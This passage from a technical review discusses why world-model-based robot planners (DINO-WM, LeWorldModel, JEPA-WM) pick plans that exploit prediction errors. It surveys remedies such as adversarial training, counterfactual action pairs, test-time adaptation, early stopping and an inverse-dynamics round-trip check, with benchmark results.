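Tian, Finn and Wu (2023), in *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction*, tested it for models that predict camera images. Their benchmark, VP2, fixes everything except the predictor. It provides two simulated scenes with a robot arm, training recordings, 310 problems in 11 task categories, and a planner. The planner uses MPPI, predicts ten frames and replans after every step. It scores predicted frames by their squared pixel difference from the goal image and, in one of the scenes, also uses a trained success classifier. Tian and colleagues tuned the planner with a perfect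 predictor and took the goal images from actual runs, so every goal was reachable.

The table compares three versions of a video model called FitVid. One version minimized only squared pixel error during training. The other two also minimized LPIPS, a measure of image difference designed to agree with human judgement, one at a low weight and one at a high weight. For each version, the table gives FVD, a standard score for how realistic predicted video looks (lower is better), and then the success rate.

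| Task | Pixel error only | Low LPIPS weight | High LPIPS weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push objects on a table | 30.7, 65% | 18.0, 67% | 24.3, 35% |
| Press a red button | 9.0, 58% | 5.9, 82% | 6.8, 32% |
| Push an upright block off a desk | 20.5, 50% | 9.8, 75% | 7.3, 83% |
| Open a slide | 15.1, 38% | 10.2, 36% | 9.8, 13% |

Success rises as the video score improves on the block task, but on the slide task the version with the best score succeeds least often. The reversal on the slide task was even larger for a second video model. Adding LPIPS at the low weight improved its FVD from 22.5 to 4.9 but reduced success from 58% to 10%, although two other image measures also got slightly worse. Tian and colleagues show one reason this can happen. A model may produce a sharp video in which the slide moves by itself, so pulling the slide doesn't improve the outcome the planner predicts.

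The comparison covers two video models in simple scenes. Tian and colleagues still consider these measures useful for judging prediction quality in general, but the measures are unreliable for choosing a model to plan with.

Cheung and He similarly found that reducing a latent model's one-step error did not reliably improve planning. They trained a released LeWorldModel checkpoint for five more passes through the PushT data and measured one-step error and planning success after each pass. The first pass reduced the error by 32% and raised success from 90.0% to 94.4%. The next four reduced the error by another 11%, but success ended at 94.7%. Across the 15 checkpoints from three training runs, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. On TwoRoom, a 93% reduction in error did not improve planning.

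A ceiling effect does not fully explain the PushT result. When the block started in a part of the table that few recordings covered, success rose from 80% to 89% after the first pass and then stopped improving. However, each evaluation used only 50 problems, so Cheung and He could not have detected gains smaller than about four to seven points.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AD-WM*, also found that success did not track error on recorded transitions or how well the model ranked a whole set of candidates. The quality of the candidates that CEM kept as elites was a better guide. Their model is trained with an extra loss that makes the action recoverable from the predictor's output. It solved 52.0% of difficult Cube problems, compared with 3.7% for a matched LeWorldModel.

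### Measuring the gap during planning

Agrawal and colleagues tracked the model-simulator gap, $c - \hat c$, throughout planning with DINO-WM on 50 unseen PointMaze trajectories. Gradient descent lowered the predicted cost, but the achieved cost did not fall with it, so the gap grew. CEM left almost no gap on these problems, although it has produced adversarial plans on others.

A plan can fail even when the gap is small. If the predicted and achieved costs are both 50, the gap is zero, but the agent may still be far from the goal.

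Agrawal and colleagues designed a remedy for each of the two causes they suspected. Online World Modeling addresses forecasts in unfamiliar latents:

1. Take a start and a goal from a recording.
2. Plan between them by gradient descent with the current model.
3. Execute the planned actions in the simulator, whether or not they reach the goal.
4. Encode the resulting frames and add them, with the planned actions, to the training data.
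5. Retrain the predictor and continue with another recording.

This training method adapts DAgger, which retrains a robot's control policy on the situations that policy leads to, using corrections from an expert. Here the simulator provides the corrections.

Adversarial World Modeling addresses the unreliable slope. It needs no new trajectories and trains the predictor on the small changes to its inputs that cause the largest errors:

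$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E\left[\max_{\lVert\delta_a\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon_a,\;\lVert\delta_z\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon_z} \lVert P_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\,a_t+\delta_a) - z_{t+1}\rVert^2\right].$$

The limits $\epsilon_a$ and $\epsilon_z$ apply to every component of the change. Finding the true maximum would be slow, so the method approximates it:

1. Start with small random changes $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ within the limits.
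2. Compute how the prediction error varies with each component of the changes.
3. Move every component by 1.25 times its limit in the direction that increases the error, then cut it back to the limit.
4. Train the predictor to output the recorded next latent from the changed inputs.

The target in the last step is slightly wrong, because a different action leads to a different outcome. The training therefore makes the predictor less sensitive to tiny changes in its inputs. This can remove small dips in the predicted cost where descent would get stuck, but training with changes that are too large could erase real differences. On Wall, success could drop considerably when the limit on changes to latents was half a standard deviation or more.

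The table shows the results on 50 problems per task, all with replanning. The first four rows are success rates. The last two are scores from 0 to 100 for how closely the final shape of a rope or a pile of particles matches the goal.

| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, online | Gradient, adversarial | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
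| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | – | 76% | 66% |
| Rope | 17.7 | – | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| Particles | 74.1 | – | 78.7 | 80.3 |

With adversarial training, gradient planning improved on every task and roughly matched CEM in about a tenth of the planning time. On PointMaze, it solved only three more problems out of 50 than CEM did. Online training did not help on PushT or Wall. It helped on PointMaze, even though Agrawal and colleagues report that it did not reduce the gap between the model and the simulator there.

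They conclude that more data coverage will not make gradient planning work and that the smoothness of the predicted cost matters more. Their plots support this, since adversarial training visibly smoothed the cost on PushT and online training did not. But the comparison was unequal because the online version trained on 6,000 PushT and 500 PointMaze trajectories, while the adversarial version used all 20,000 and 2,000.

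It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the worst-case changes and how much from extra training. On Wall, Agrawal and colleagues tried a range of limits on the changes to latents and actions, including zero for both, a setting that amounts to ordinary further training. They saw no consistent difference until the limit for latents became large. In a similar case, Cheung and He first attributed an accuracy gain to an added loss, but five more passes of ordinary training produced the whole gain. Tests of adversarial training should therefore include the same amount of ordinary training as a control.

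### Trying two actions from the same state

Wu and colleagues instead collect the missing comparisons. Their method, Fork-JEPA, restores the simulator to a recorded state and executes both the recorded action $a$ and an alternative $a'$. Let $h^a$ and $h^{a'}$ be the encoded outcomes and $\hat h^a$ and $\hat h^{a'}$ the predicted ones. The added loss is

$$\big\lVert (\hat h^a - \hat h^{a'}) - (h^a - h^{a'})\big\rVert^2 .$$

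Both outcomes start from the same state, so to a first approximation the subtraction leaves only the effect of the actions. But it also hides any error that both predictions share, and such an error can still reverse the ranking, as in Min and colleagues' analysis. Fork-JEPA therefore keeps the ordinary prediction loss and also trains a "lookback" network to recover the previous latent from the next one and the action, which discourages the encoder from merging different states.

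With 1,000 pairs for TwoRoom and Cube and 2,000 for PushT, success rose from 86% to 100% on TwoRoom, from 66% to 80% on Cube and from 92% to 94% on PushT. Not all of this gain came from the pairs. On TwoRoom, lookback alone also reached 100%, while the pairs alone reached only 88%. The clearest evidence that the pairs help is from DINO-WM, where the encoder stayed frozen and adding the pairs raised success from 75% to 90% on PushT and from 82% to 88% on Cube.

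Other methods use imagined interventions, which don't require restoring states. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) has the model forecast several action sequences from one situation and uses these forecasts in training to keep different interventions distinct. The forecasts contain no real frames, so they can't show when an action's real effect differs from the prediction.

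Wu and colleagues compared imagined and measured pairs. One test used a world with four hidden zones, where the same action has different effects depending on the zone. The zone column gives success on problems that cross between zones, and the last column gives the error in predicted action effects in the worst zone.

| Training | TwoRoom | Cube | Between zones | Action-effect error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
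| LeWorldModel | 86% | 66% | 35% | 0.739 |
| Imagined pairs | 96% | 70% | 54% | 1.034 |
| Measured pairs (Fork-JEPA) | 100% | 80% | 68% | 0.221 |

Imagined pairs improved planning but made the predicted effects of actions less accurate. Lookback alone reached 61% between zones, more than the version with imagined pairs.

### Training on which candidates succeed

*D-JEPA* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains on the outcomes of whole plans. For LeWorldModel on PushT, the paper reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between predicted and achieved cost over a full set of candidates, but only 0.11 among the four with the lowest predicted cost. When those four included both successes and failures, the model ranked the failure ahead of the success in 49% of success-failure pairs, about the same as guessing.

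To correct this, they execute the candidates from a restored state and label each as a success or failure. A small network then processes all the candidates together and learns to adjust their ranking by a limited amount. On 256 PushT problems, the full system solved 87.9%, compared with 83.6% for LeWorldModel and 85.2% for JEPA-WM, the best single model. On 128 Reacher problems, it solved 93.8%, compared with 86.7% for LeWorldModel.

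Most of the improvement comes from the new ranking, not from better predictions. Another latent model solved 77.0% of the PushT problems. Retraining the last part of its predictor raised success to 79.7%, while the ranking network, which also used LeWorldModel's predictions, reached 87.1%. These tests used a fixed set of candidate plans, so they don't show whether the correction would still work in a search that keeps generating new plans to get a better score.

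*Skill-JEPA* (2026) changes the actions instead of the ranking. It trains the world model together with an autoencoder for action sequences, and the planner searches over the resulting "skills" so that more of its samples resemble actions from the training data.

### Updating the model during an episode

All of these remedies finish before the agent starts its task. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, continue training while the agent acts:

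1. Plan with the current model and execute the first block of actions.
2. Store the frames before and after, along with the actions, and keep the five most recent transitions.
3. Take one gradient step that reduces the prediction error on these transitions, changing only the last layers of the encoder and predictor.
4. Plan again with the updated model.
5. Restore the original weights at the end of the episode.

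The update needs no reward or labels and adds 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each planning call. Its benefit depends on how well the original model fits the task. In a familiar PointMaze layout, success with CEM stayed at about 84%. In unfamiliar mazes it rose from 49.3% to 55.3%, or to 70.7% when the update changed the first layer of the predictor instead of the last. On PushObj, a version of PushT with blocks of several shapes, success nearly doubled for unseen shapes. A model trained on 1,000 recordings of one shape improved from 28.1% to 60.8% on that kind of task, while a frozen model with 16 times as many recordings reached 43.5%. The gains were modest when either the block or the fixed T-shaped mark, which is only a visual reference, was coloured red, probably because the model used colour to tell the two apart.

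It would be natural to assume that the updated model better predicts how different actions change the outcome. Zou, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *GOALPOST*, tested this on PushObj. They split the change that an update makes to the predictions into a shift $\delta$ shared by all candidates and a remainder that differs between them. For a cost based on latent distance, the shared shift has the same effect as moving the goal:

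$$\lVert (\hat z + \delta) - z_g\rVert^2 = \lVert \hat z - (z_g - \delta)\rVert^2 .$$

Zou and colleagues then ran the planner with each part of AdaJEPA's update separately. The frozen model solved 34.1% of the problems, and the full update added 25.4 percentage points. Adding only the shift shared across actions to the frozen predictions recovered 94% of that gain, while the remainder alone recovered none. Random shifts of the same size did not help. They also executed the candidates and found that the update had reduced the shared part of the error by 22.3% but the part that differs between actions by only 3.0%.

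On PushObj, AdaJEPA works mostly by correcting the planner's aim after each observation. Quadrupling the learning rate made predictions on held-out recordings clearly worse but increased the gain in success to 29.9 points. This explanation does not cover every case. Adding the shift helped in all 32 settings Zou and colleagues tested, but removing it eliminated most of the gain in only 18.

When the physics changes, giving the planner a new objective may not be enough. *JEPA-TTT* (2026), whose planner maximizes a predicted reward instead of matching a goal image, shows cases in which the frozen model ranked a worse plan first and the adapted model restored the right order. According to Zou and colleagues, *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) extends AdaJEPA by adding the planning cost to the update. However, such an update can lower the predicted cost simply by making the forecasts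 too optimistic.

### Access to a simulator or a robot

The remedies differ in what they require beyond the original recordings, and only two have results from a physical robot.

| Remedy | Additional requirement | Result on a physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Online World Modeling | Simulator that can start from recorded states | None |
| Adversarial World Modeling | None except computation | None |
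| Action-recovery loss (AD-WM) | None except computation | Pick-and-place from 42.2% to 71.1% |
| Fork-JEPA | Two executions from each restored state | None |
| D-JEPA | Executed candidates with success labels | Pushing and stacking from 64% to 81% |
| AdaJEPA | New frames and replanning during the task | None |

Qiu and colleagues kept the V-JEPA 2 encoder frozen and trained their predictor on DROID, a collection of robot-arm recordings, without any data from their own laboratory. Since the encoder was frozen, the improvement must come from the predictor. D-JEPA's result comes from 100 trials in which both methods started from the same arrangements and used V-JEPA 2-AC as the planner.

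Adversarial training is easy to try on robot recordings because it needs only about twice as many backward passes as usual. Agrawal and colleagues applied it to recordings of people wearing cameras and motion sensors, where each action has 48 components. On longer sequences, it brought the planned body pose closer to the recorded one. But nobody executed these plans, and it is not yet clear whether the method would run reliably and fast enough on a robot.

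Fork-JEPA has to restore states, which could be a serious obstacle outside a simulator, but it may not have to restore them exactly. Wu and colleagues deliberately misplaced the starting states in their four-zone world by up to 8.7 times the typical effect of an action. Success between zones stayed within seven points of the result with exact restoration, although the error in predicted action effects rose from 0.22 to 6.66. Resetting a real scene by hand might therefore be accurate enough for training, but this still needs to be tested on a robot.

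## Searching without selecting the model's errors

Better training reduces a predictor's errors but does not remove them. A search that compares more plans is more likely to find one whose predicted outcome is much better than its actual outcome. A developer can also change the search, without changing the world model, so that it selects fewer of these plans.

### How a bad plan gets the lowest predicted cost

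Suppose a search has found a plan that reaches the goal, and its predicted and achieved costs are both 5. The search also scores 300 bad plans, each with an achieved cost of 10. Their predicted costs are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2.

A bad plan looks better than the good one only if its error is below −5, which happens to about one plan in 160. Among 300 bad plans, though, the lowest predicted cost averages about 4.2. In 85% of these searches, at least one bad plan has a predicted cost below 5, so the planner executes a bad plan and the achieved cost is 10. With only 30 bad plans, this would happen in 17% of searches. If the errors had a standard deviation of 1, it would happen less than once in 10,000 searches, even with 300 bad plans.

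*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option tends to be too high. In one of the paper's examples, three options are all worth zero and the errors have a standard deviation of one, yet the highest estimate averages 0.85. The average overestimate shrinks as the true values move further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their figures.

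Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods. This makes the expectations more realistic, but it does not necessarily change the choice. If a planner moved every predicted cost halfway towards the average, the order of the plans would stay the same. To choose differently, the planner needs information that distinguishes plans with underestimated costs from good ones.

Jia and colleagues derive a limit on how much the selection effect can cost. Write the predicted cost as $\hat c(a) = c(a) + \epsilon(a)$, where $\epsilon$ is the prediction error. If the planner selects $\hat a$ although $a^*$ has the lowest achieved cost, then $\hat c(\hat a) \le \hat c(a^*)$, and therefore

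$$c(\hat a) - c(a^*) \le \epsilon(a^*) - \epsilon(\hat a).$$

The loss is at most the difference between the largest and the smallest error. For $N$ fixed candidates with errors of typical size $\sigma$ that do not depend on the achieved costs, this gives

$$\mathbb E[c(\hat a)] - c(a^*) \le 2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

The limit is proportional to $\sigma$ but grows slowly with $N$. Increasing the number of candidates from 300 to 9,000 raises it by only about a quarter. $\sigma$ covers only the part of the error that differs between plans, because an error shared by all plans does not change their ranking.

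Jia and colleagues also tested the effect on fixed sets of plans. For each of 168 Metaworld tasks, they retrieved 30 recorded action sequences and executed them all. At least one sequence succeeded in 95% of the tasks. Choosing by achieved cost found a successful sequence in 80% of the tasks, but choosing by DINO-WM's predicted cost found one in only 50%, little better than a random choice (45%). In the tasks where the model ranked the sequences worst, choosing from more sequences reduced success from 42% to 32%.

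A real search differs from these fixed sets because CEM samples each new round around the elites of the last one. Similar plans probably have similar errors, so if some elites have low predicted costs only because the model underestimates them, the next round contains more plans like them. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the risk that the optimizer keeps concentrating on action sequences whose errors happen to be favourable.

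In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a single round of CEM on Wall with DINO-WM and compared each candidate's predicted cost with its achieved cost. In round 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their achieved costs. By round 20, only 44% did, and the rest was prediction error.

### Executing the plan after every round

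Most evaluations execute only the search's final plan, so they can't show whether an earlier plan was better. Tian and colleagues therefore executed CEM's plan after each of its 30 rounds, always from the same starting state. They used 148 Wall problems with DINO-WM, and 200 problems each on Cube and TwoRoom with LeWorldModel.

On Wall, the current plan's success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and to 28% when the search ran for 60. The median predicted cost kept falling, but the achieved cost rose after round 11. Success fell from a peak of 68% to 64% on Cube and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom. The predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on these tasks.

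This procedure also gives a test of whether a planner needs repair. It requires a simulator but no training:

1. Run the planner once on each of about 50 problems with its usual budget, and save its plan after every round.
2. Restore the starting state and execute each saved plan.
3. Count the problems that at least one of the saved plans solves.
4. Count how many of those problems the final plan fails, and divide by the first count.

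In 122 of the 148 Wall problems, at least one plan succeeded, but the final plan failed in 64 of those 122, an adversarial rate of 52%. Tian and colleagues applied the test to thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the rate was between 14% and 68%, and in the other six it was at most 8%. The seven include both CEM and MPPI and all three world models in the study.

The rate counts a problem as solved if any of 30 plans succeeds, so it overstates what the planner could gain by stopping at the right round. On Wall, CEM solved about 83 problems at its best single round and 58 at the end, so stopping at that round would have solved about 25 more problems, not 64. Some plans may also be near the edge of the success zone and move in and out of it between rounds. This can't explain the steep decline on Wall, but it may explain part of the rate on Cube, where the final plan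 failed on 25 problems that an earlier plan had solved, although success fell only four percentage points from its peak.

Choosing the plan with the lowest predicted cost from all rounds would not recover the lost problems. Tian and colleagues could compare an earlier successful plan with the final failed plan on 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems, and the failed plan had the lower predicted cost in every case.

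### Why the predicted outcome does not expose a bad plan

Another possible remedy is to detect adversarial plans and discard them. Tian and colleagues tested several scores on plans from problems that CEM had solved in an earlier round. They evaluated each score by its AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

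| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the last predicted latent to the nearest training latent | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Novelty scores fail because the search selects plans whose predicted outcome looks like the goal, and the goal is an ordinary image. The predicted outcomes of all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall, and 95% of those on Cube, were as close to the training data as a real frame is. The two scores based on actions did slightly better than the novelty scores on Wall, where some adversarial plans use unusually large actions, but no better on Cube.

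### Checking the planned actions against the predicted states

The predicted outcome can look normal even though the planned actions could not have produced it. To check for this, a planner can use an inverse-dynamics model to infer actions from successive predicted latents, then compare them with the planned actions. *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) adds the mismatch at each step to the planning cost and reports improvements across four world models and six tasks.

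Tian and colleagues found that this comparison needs to change when the model predicts only one latent per block of five actions. Suppose a dot moves along a line by the sum of its actions. The blocks $(1,1,1,1,1)$ and $(3,0,2,0,0)$ both move it by 5, so they connect the same two latents. A network given only these latents cannot determine which block the agent executed. To minimize squared error, it outputs the average of all the blocks that fit, for example 1 for each action. The second block then gets a penalty of $4+1+1+1+1 = 8$, even if the world model predicted its outcome perfectly.

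More generally, let $a$ be a block of $k$ actions with sum $s(a)$, and let $\tilde g$ be the network's estimate of the whole block. The squared error splits into two parts:

$$\lVert \tilde g - a\rVert^2 = \tfrac1k \lVert s(\tilde g) - s(a)\rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde g^{\perp} - a^{\perp}\rVert^2 .$$

The symbol $\perp$ marks what is left after subtracting the block's average action from each of its actions. The first part compares the two blocks' sums, and the second compares how the blocks distribute their movement over time. If the next state depends only on the sum, the latents contain no information about that timing. The second part then can't, on average, fall below the variance among blocks with the same start and sum, however good the network is.

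Tian and colleagues therefore train a small network $g$ to infer only the sum. On TwoRoom, it predicts the sums for held-out blocks with an $R^2$ of 0.96. A network trained to infer the single actions has an $R^2$ of −0.04, slightly worse than guessing their average. Using more than twenty times the parameters and three times the training raised that score by at most 0.02.

They call the method the round-trip check, because it goes from actions to predicted latents and back. For a plan of $H$ blocks, the mismatch is

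$$r(a) = \frac1H \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \lVert g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\rVert^2 ,$$

and the planner minimizes

$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \lambda\, r(a), \qquad \lambda = \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)} .$$

$\sigma(\hat c)$ and $\sigma(r)$ are the standard deviations over the candidates in the current round. Their ratio puts the two terms on the same scale, so the developer only has to choose $\beta$. Tian and colleagues chose $\beta$ using about 50 separate problems per task. The world model and the rest of the search stay the same. For Wall, the network took 4.5 minutes to train and lengthened planning by 0.2%. For Cube, it took 15 minutes to train and lengthened planning by 3.1%.

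The penalized search prefers a genuine plan to an adversarial one if $\tilde c(a^{\text{gen}}) < \tilde c(a^{\text{adv}})$, which is the same as

$$\lambda\,\big[r(a^{\text{adv}}) - r(a^{\text{gen}})\big] > \hat c(a^{\text{gen}}) - \hat c(a^{\text{adv}}).$$

In the earlier example, the right-hand side is $5 - 4.2 = 0.8$. If the adversarial plan has a mismatch of 0.6 and the genuine plan has one of 0.1, the check reverses the choice once $\lambda$ is above 1.6. The mismatch only has to be larger for adversarial plans by enough to cancel their advantage in predicted cost, even if it does not identify them reliably.

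The condition also suggests that the check may miss some impossible plans. If the model predicts that ordinary steps carry a dot through a wall, the network may infer those same steps from the predicted movement, which would make the mismatch close to zero.

### Where the check helps

On Wall, the check raised the success of CEM's final plan from 39% to 76% and reduced the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. On Cube, success rose from 64% to 79%. The next table gives the results for all thirteen combinations, without replanning.

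| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success without check | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
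| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWorldModel | PushT | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

For MPPI, the adversarial rate refers to the mean plan, while the success rates refer to the sampled plan that the released planner executes.

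Success rose in all seven combinations with a high adversarial rate, and five of the gains were statistically significant. The gain on Reacher was small even though the adversarial rate was 47%. Reacher's actions are torques on two joints, and their effects don't simply add within a block.

The check brought no significant gain in the six combinations with low adversarial rates. Success fell in five of them, most with JEPA-WM on PushT. If the predicted cost already ranks plans well, an added penalty can misorder good plans. On PointMaze, the sum is probably also a poor target, because a force applied early in a block has more time to move the ball than the same force applied late. Across fourteen settings, the rank correlation between the adversarial rate and the gain was 0.85, so the rate is worth measuring before adding the check.

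The fourteenth setting was a corrected TwoRoom model. Tian and colleagues recomputed the statistics that one type of layer in LeWorldModel uses to normalize its inputs. This reduced the validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012 but raised CEM's adversarial rate from 7% to 10%. In this setting, the check improved success from 76% to 85%.

Replanning reduces the benefit on some tasks. With each benchmark's usual replanning, the check raised success from 70% to 81% on Cube, but only from 88% to 89% on Wall and from 85% to 87% on TwoRoom. Wall's standard protocol stops each search after ten rounds, before the plans get worse, and a second plan can correct the first. The first plan alone still solved more Wall problems with the check (66%) than without it (54%).

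### The labelling error behind the Wall result

Tian and colleagues traced the high adversarial rate on Wall to the training data. In the recorded frames, the agent moves two units per unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving only one. DINO-WM receives both, so it learns one rate for images and another for positions. Its validation loss looks normal, but during planning it predicts only half the change in position that an action causes, and the adversarial plans use actions that are too large.

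Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised CEM's success from 39% to 82% and reduced the adversarial rate to 5%. Reading the correct positions from the frames instead of the simulator worked about as well, with 85% success. On 50 problems, a control model fine-tuned the same way on the original labels solved 42%, compared with 84% for the model fine-tuned on corrected labels, so the improvement did not come from the extra training.

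The round-trip check reached 76% without any correction, and the difference from 82% was not statistically significant. The check is therefore useful when nobody knows the labels are wrong. But the largest gain for CEM comes from a model with a fault that a developer could repair directly, so the 15-point gain on Cube is probably a better guide to what the check can do for a model trained on correct data.

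### Comparing other changes to the search

Tian and colleagues compared the check with several other remedies on the same problems. The table gives the success rate of the final plan, without replanning. A dash means they report no result.

| Search | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CEM | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Actions clipped to the training range | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Stopped at a round chosen on separate problems | 56% | 68% | 77% |
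| 900 candidates per round instead of 300 | 45% | 59% | 76% |
| 60 rounds instead of 30 | 28% | 64% | 75% |
| Penalty for disagreement among five predictors | 61% | – | – |
| Mismatch of single actions | 64% | 71% | 78% |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |

Clipping prevents the search from using actions larger than any in the recordings. It reduced the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%. On Cube, only 3% of the planned actions were outside the range, and the rate stayed at 16% because a plan can combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts. On TwoRoom, clipping reduced the adversarial rate from 7% to 1% but also reduced success, so a low adversarial rate alone does not make a planner good.

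Some tasks still need limits on the actions. *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models* (2026) reports that CEM without limits drives the agent out of the arena on PushT. On Cube, adding limits reduced success by a few points for two of the study's models.

Early stopping requires no extra computation at planning time and, among searches that use the ordinary cost, gave most of the available benefit on Wall and Cube. Even the best single round, chosen with knowledge of the test results, solved no more than 56%, 68% and 80%. Early stopping ends the search before it selects too many of the model's errors, whereas the round-trip check changes which plans the search selects. The search still needs a limit with the check, since success on Wall fell from 76% after 30 rounds to 65% after 60.

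A larger search can help with search failures. Jia and colleagues tried four times as many candidates per round. On PushT, success with DINO-WM rose from 62 to 70 of 96 problems. On Metaworld, the larger search reduced the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but success fell from 45 to 43. With JEPA-WM on Metaworld, success rose from 27 to 34, which could be due to chance.

An ensemble penalizes plans on which its predictors disagree, on the assumption that they disagree where they are unreliable. For the Wall test, Tian and colleagues trained four more predictors and combined them with the released one. This worked less well than the round-trip check, possibly because predictors trained on the same incorrect positions make the same mistakes and so do not disagree.

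The comparison with single actions uses ACID's target and reported weights, but the same small network and training data as the round-trip check, so it tests the target rather than the complete ACID system. With replanning, this version reduced success on Wall from 88% to 76%. A larger weight reduced its success on all three tasks, whereas success with the round-trip check changed by at most four points. If the world model predicts a state after every action, each block contains only one action and the two targets are the same.

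### Keeping plans close to familiar behaviour

Researchers knew about this problem before they planned with image latents. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, described planning as an adversarial attack on the agent's own model. Their planners used physical measurements and a known reward instead of images. In a simulated chemical reactor with three valves, gradient-based planning produced abrupt valve movements, and the real outcome was far from the predicted one, even though the model had learned from about half a million recorded steps.

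Their remedy trains a network to remove random noise from short segments of recorded states and actions. For a segment $x$ from familiar behaviour, the network's output $g(x)$ is close to $x$. For an unfamiliar one, the output moves towards the recordings. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma_n$, the ideal network outputs

$$g(x) = x + \sigma_n^2\, \nabla_x \log p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the density of the noisy training segments. The planner subtracts a penalty proportional to $\lVert g(x)-x\rVert^2$ from the predicted reward.

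On Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged running task, adding the penalty raised CEM's average reward from 10,955 to 12,967, although the standard deviations were around 3,000. Gradient-based planning failed completely without the penalty and scored 12,796 with it. On Cartpole, where the agent controls a single action and the model was already accurate, the penalty made no noticeable difference. The penalty also discourages good plans that look unfamiliar. When Boney and colleagues used it while an agent was still collecting data, performance stopped improving after about ten episodes.

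Jia and colleagues stay close to familiar behaviour by using recorded actions directly. They search the demonstrations for segments in which the agent's start and end positions resemble the current and desired ones. To warm-start CEM, they replace some of its first random candidates with 100 of these segments. This raised success on the PushT problems from 62 to 80 of 96 with DINO-WM, and on Wall from 39 to 59 of 64.

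When the model ranks plans badly, Jia and colleagues execute the average of the 30 closest segments without using the model. On the 168 Metaworld tasks, this average solved 127, the warm start solved about 100, and letting the model choose among the same 30 segments solved at most 87. On Wall, the average solved only 3 of 64 problems because the recorded agents pass through the door at different times.

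Which method is better depends on the quality of the model. On PushT, with DINO-WM's predictor at full precision, the warm start solved 86 of 96 new problems and the average solved 53. When the predictor's numerical precision was reduced to 4 bits, the warm start solved only 6, while the average still solved 53. The average also requires the intended final position of the robot's hand. Without it, the average solved 13 Metaworld tasks instead of 127.

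In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to propose plans, and they used the world model mainly to choose among them. They started from H-JEPA, a planner that finds subgoals and actions by gradient descent, and tested it on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot moves through a maze. In 300 restored states, they executed eight plans from each of three sources. The prediction gap in the table is the achieved error minus the predicted error, averaged over all plans.

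| Source of the eight plans | Rank correlation with real outcomes | Model picks the best plan | Achieved error of the selected plan | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recordings that start in a similar state | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Trained proposal network | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Picking at random would find the best plan 12.5% of the time. The same model therefore gave useful rankings for recorded and proposed plans but not for plans that the search had optimized against it. Recorded plans were the easiest to rank, but they gave the worst outcome because Liu and colleagues retrieved them without considering the goal.

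Their planner improves each proposal with a few gradient steps and adds a penalty for moving away from the original. For a proposal $a_{\text{prop}}$ of $n$ numbers and an adjusted plan $a$, the penalty is $0.1\,\lVert a - a_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2/n$. The planner then uses the world model to pick the plan with the lowest cost, excluding this penalty. With one AntMaze model, success was 84.0% with no gradient steps, 94.7% with two and 90.7% with twenty.

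Across three independently trained AntMaze models, five gradient steps raised the success rate from H-JEPA's 67.6% to 89.1% and used about 1/26 of the computation. On Cube, executing a single proposal, without using the world model to choose among several, solved every problem, so the gain on that task comes from learning to imitate the recordings. A single proposal solved only 44.7% of AntMaze problems, so the choice among proposals mattered there.

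### Is CEM robust to model error?

Developers often choose CEM because they expect it to tolerate an imperfect model. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) gives this reason, describing CEM as robust to compounding errors. Agrawal and colleagues found a tiny model-simulator gap for CEM, which seems to support this view but also seems to conflict with an adversarial rate of 52%.

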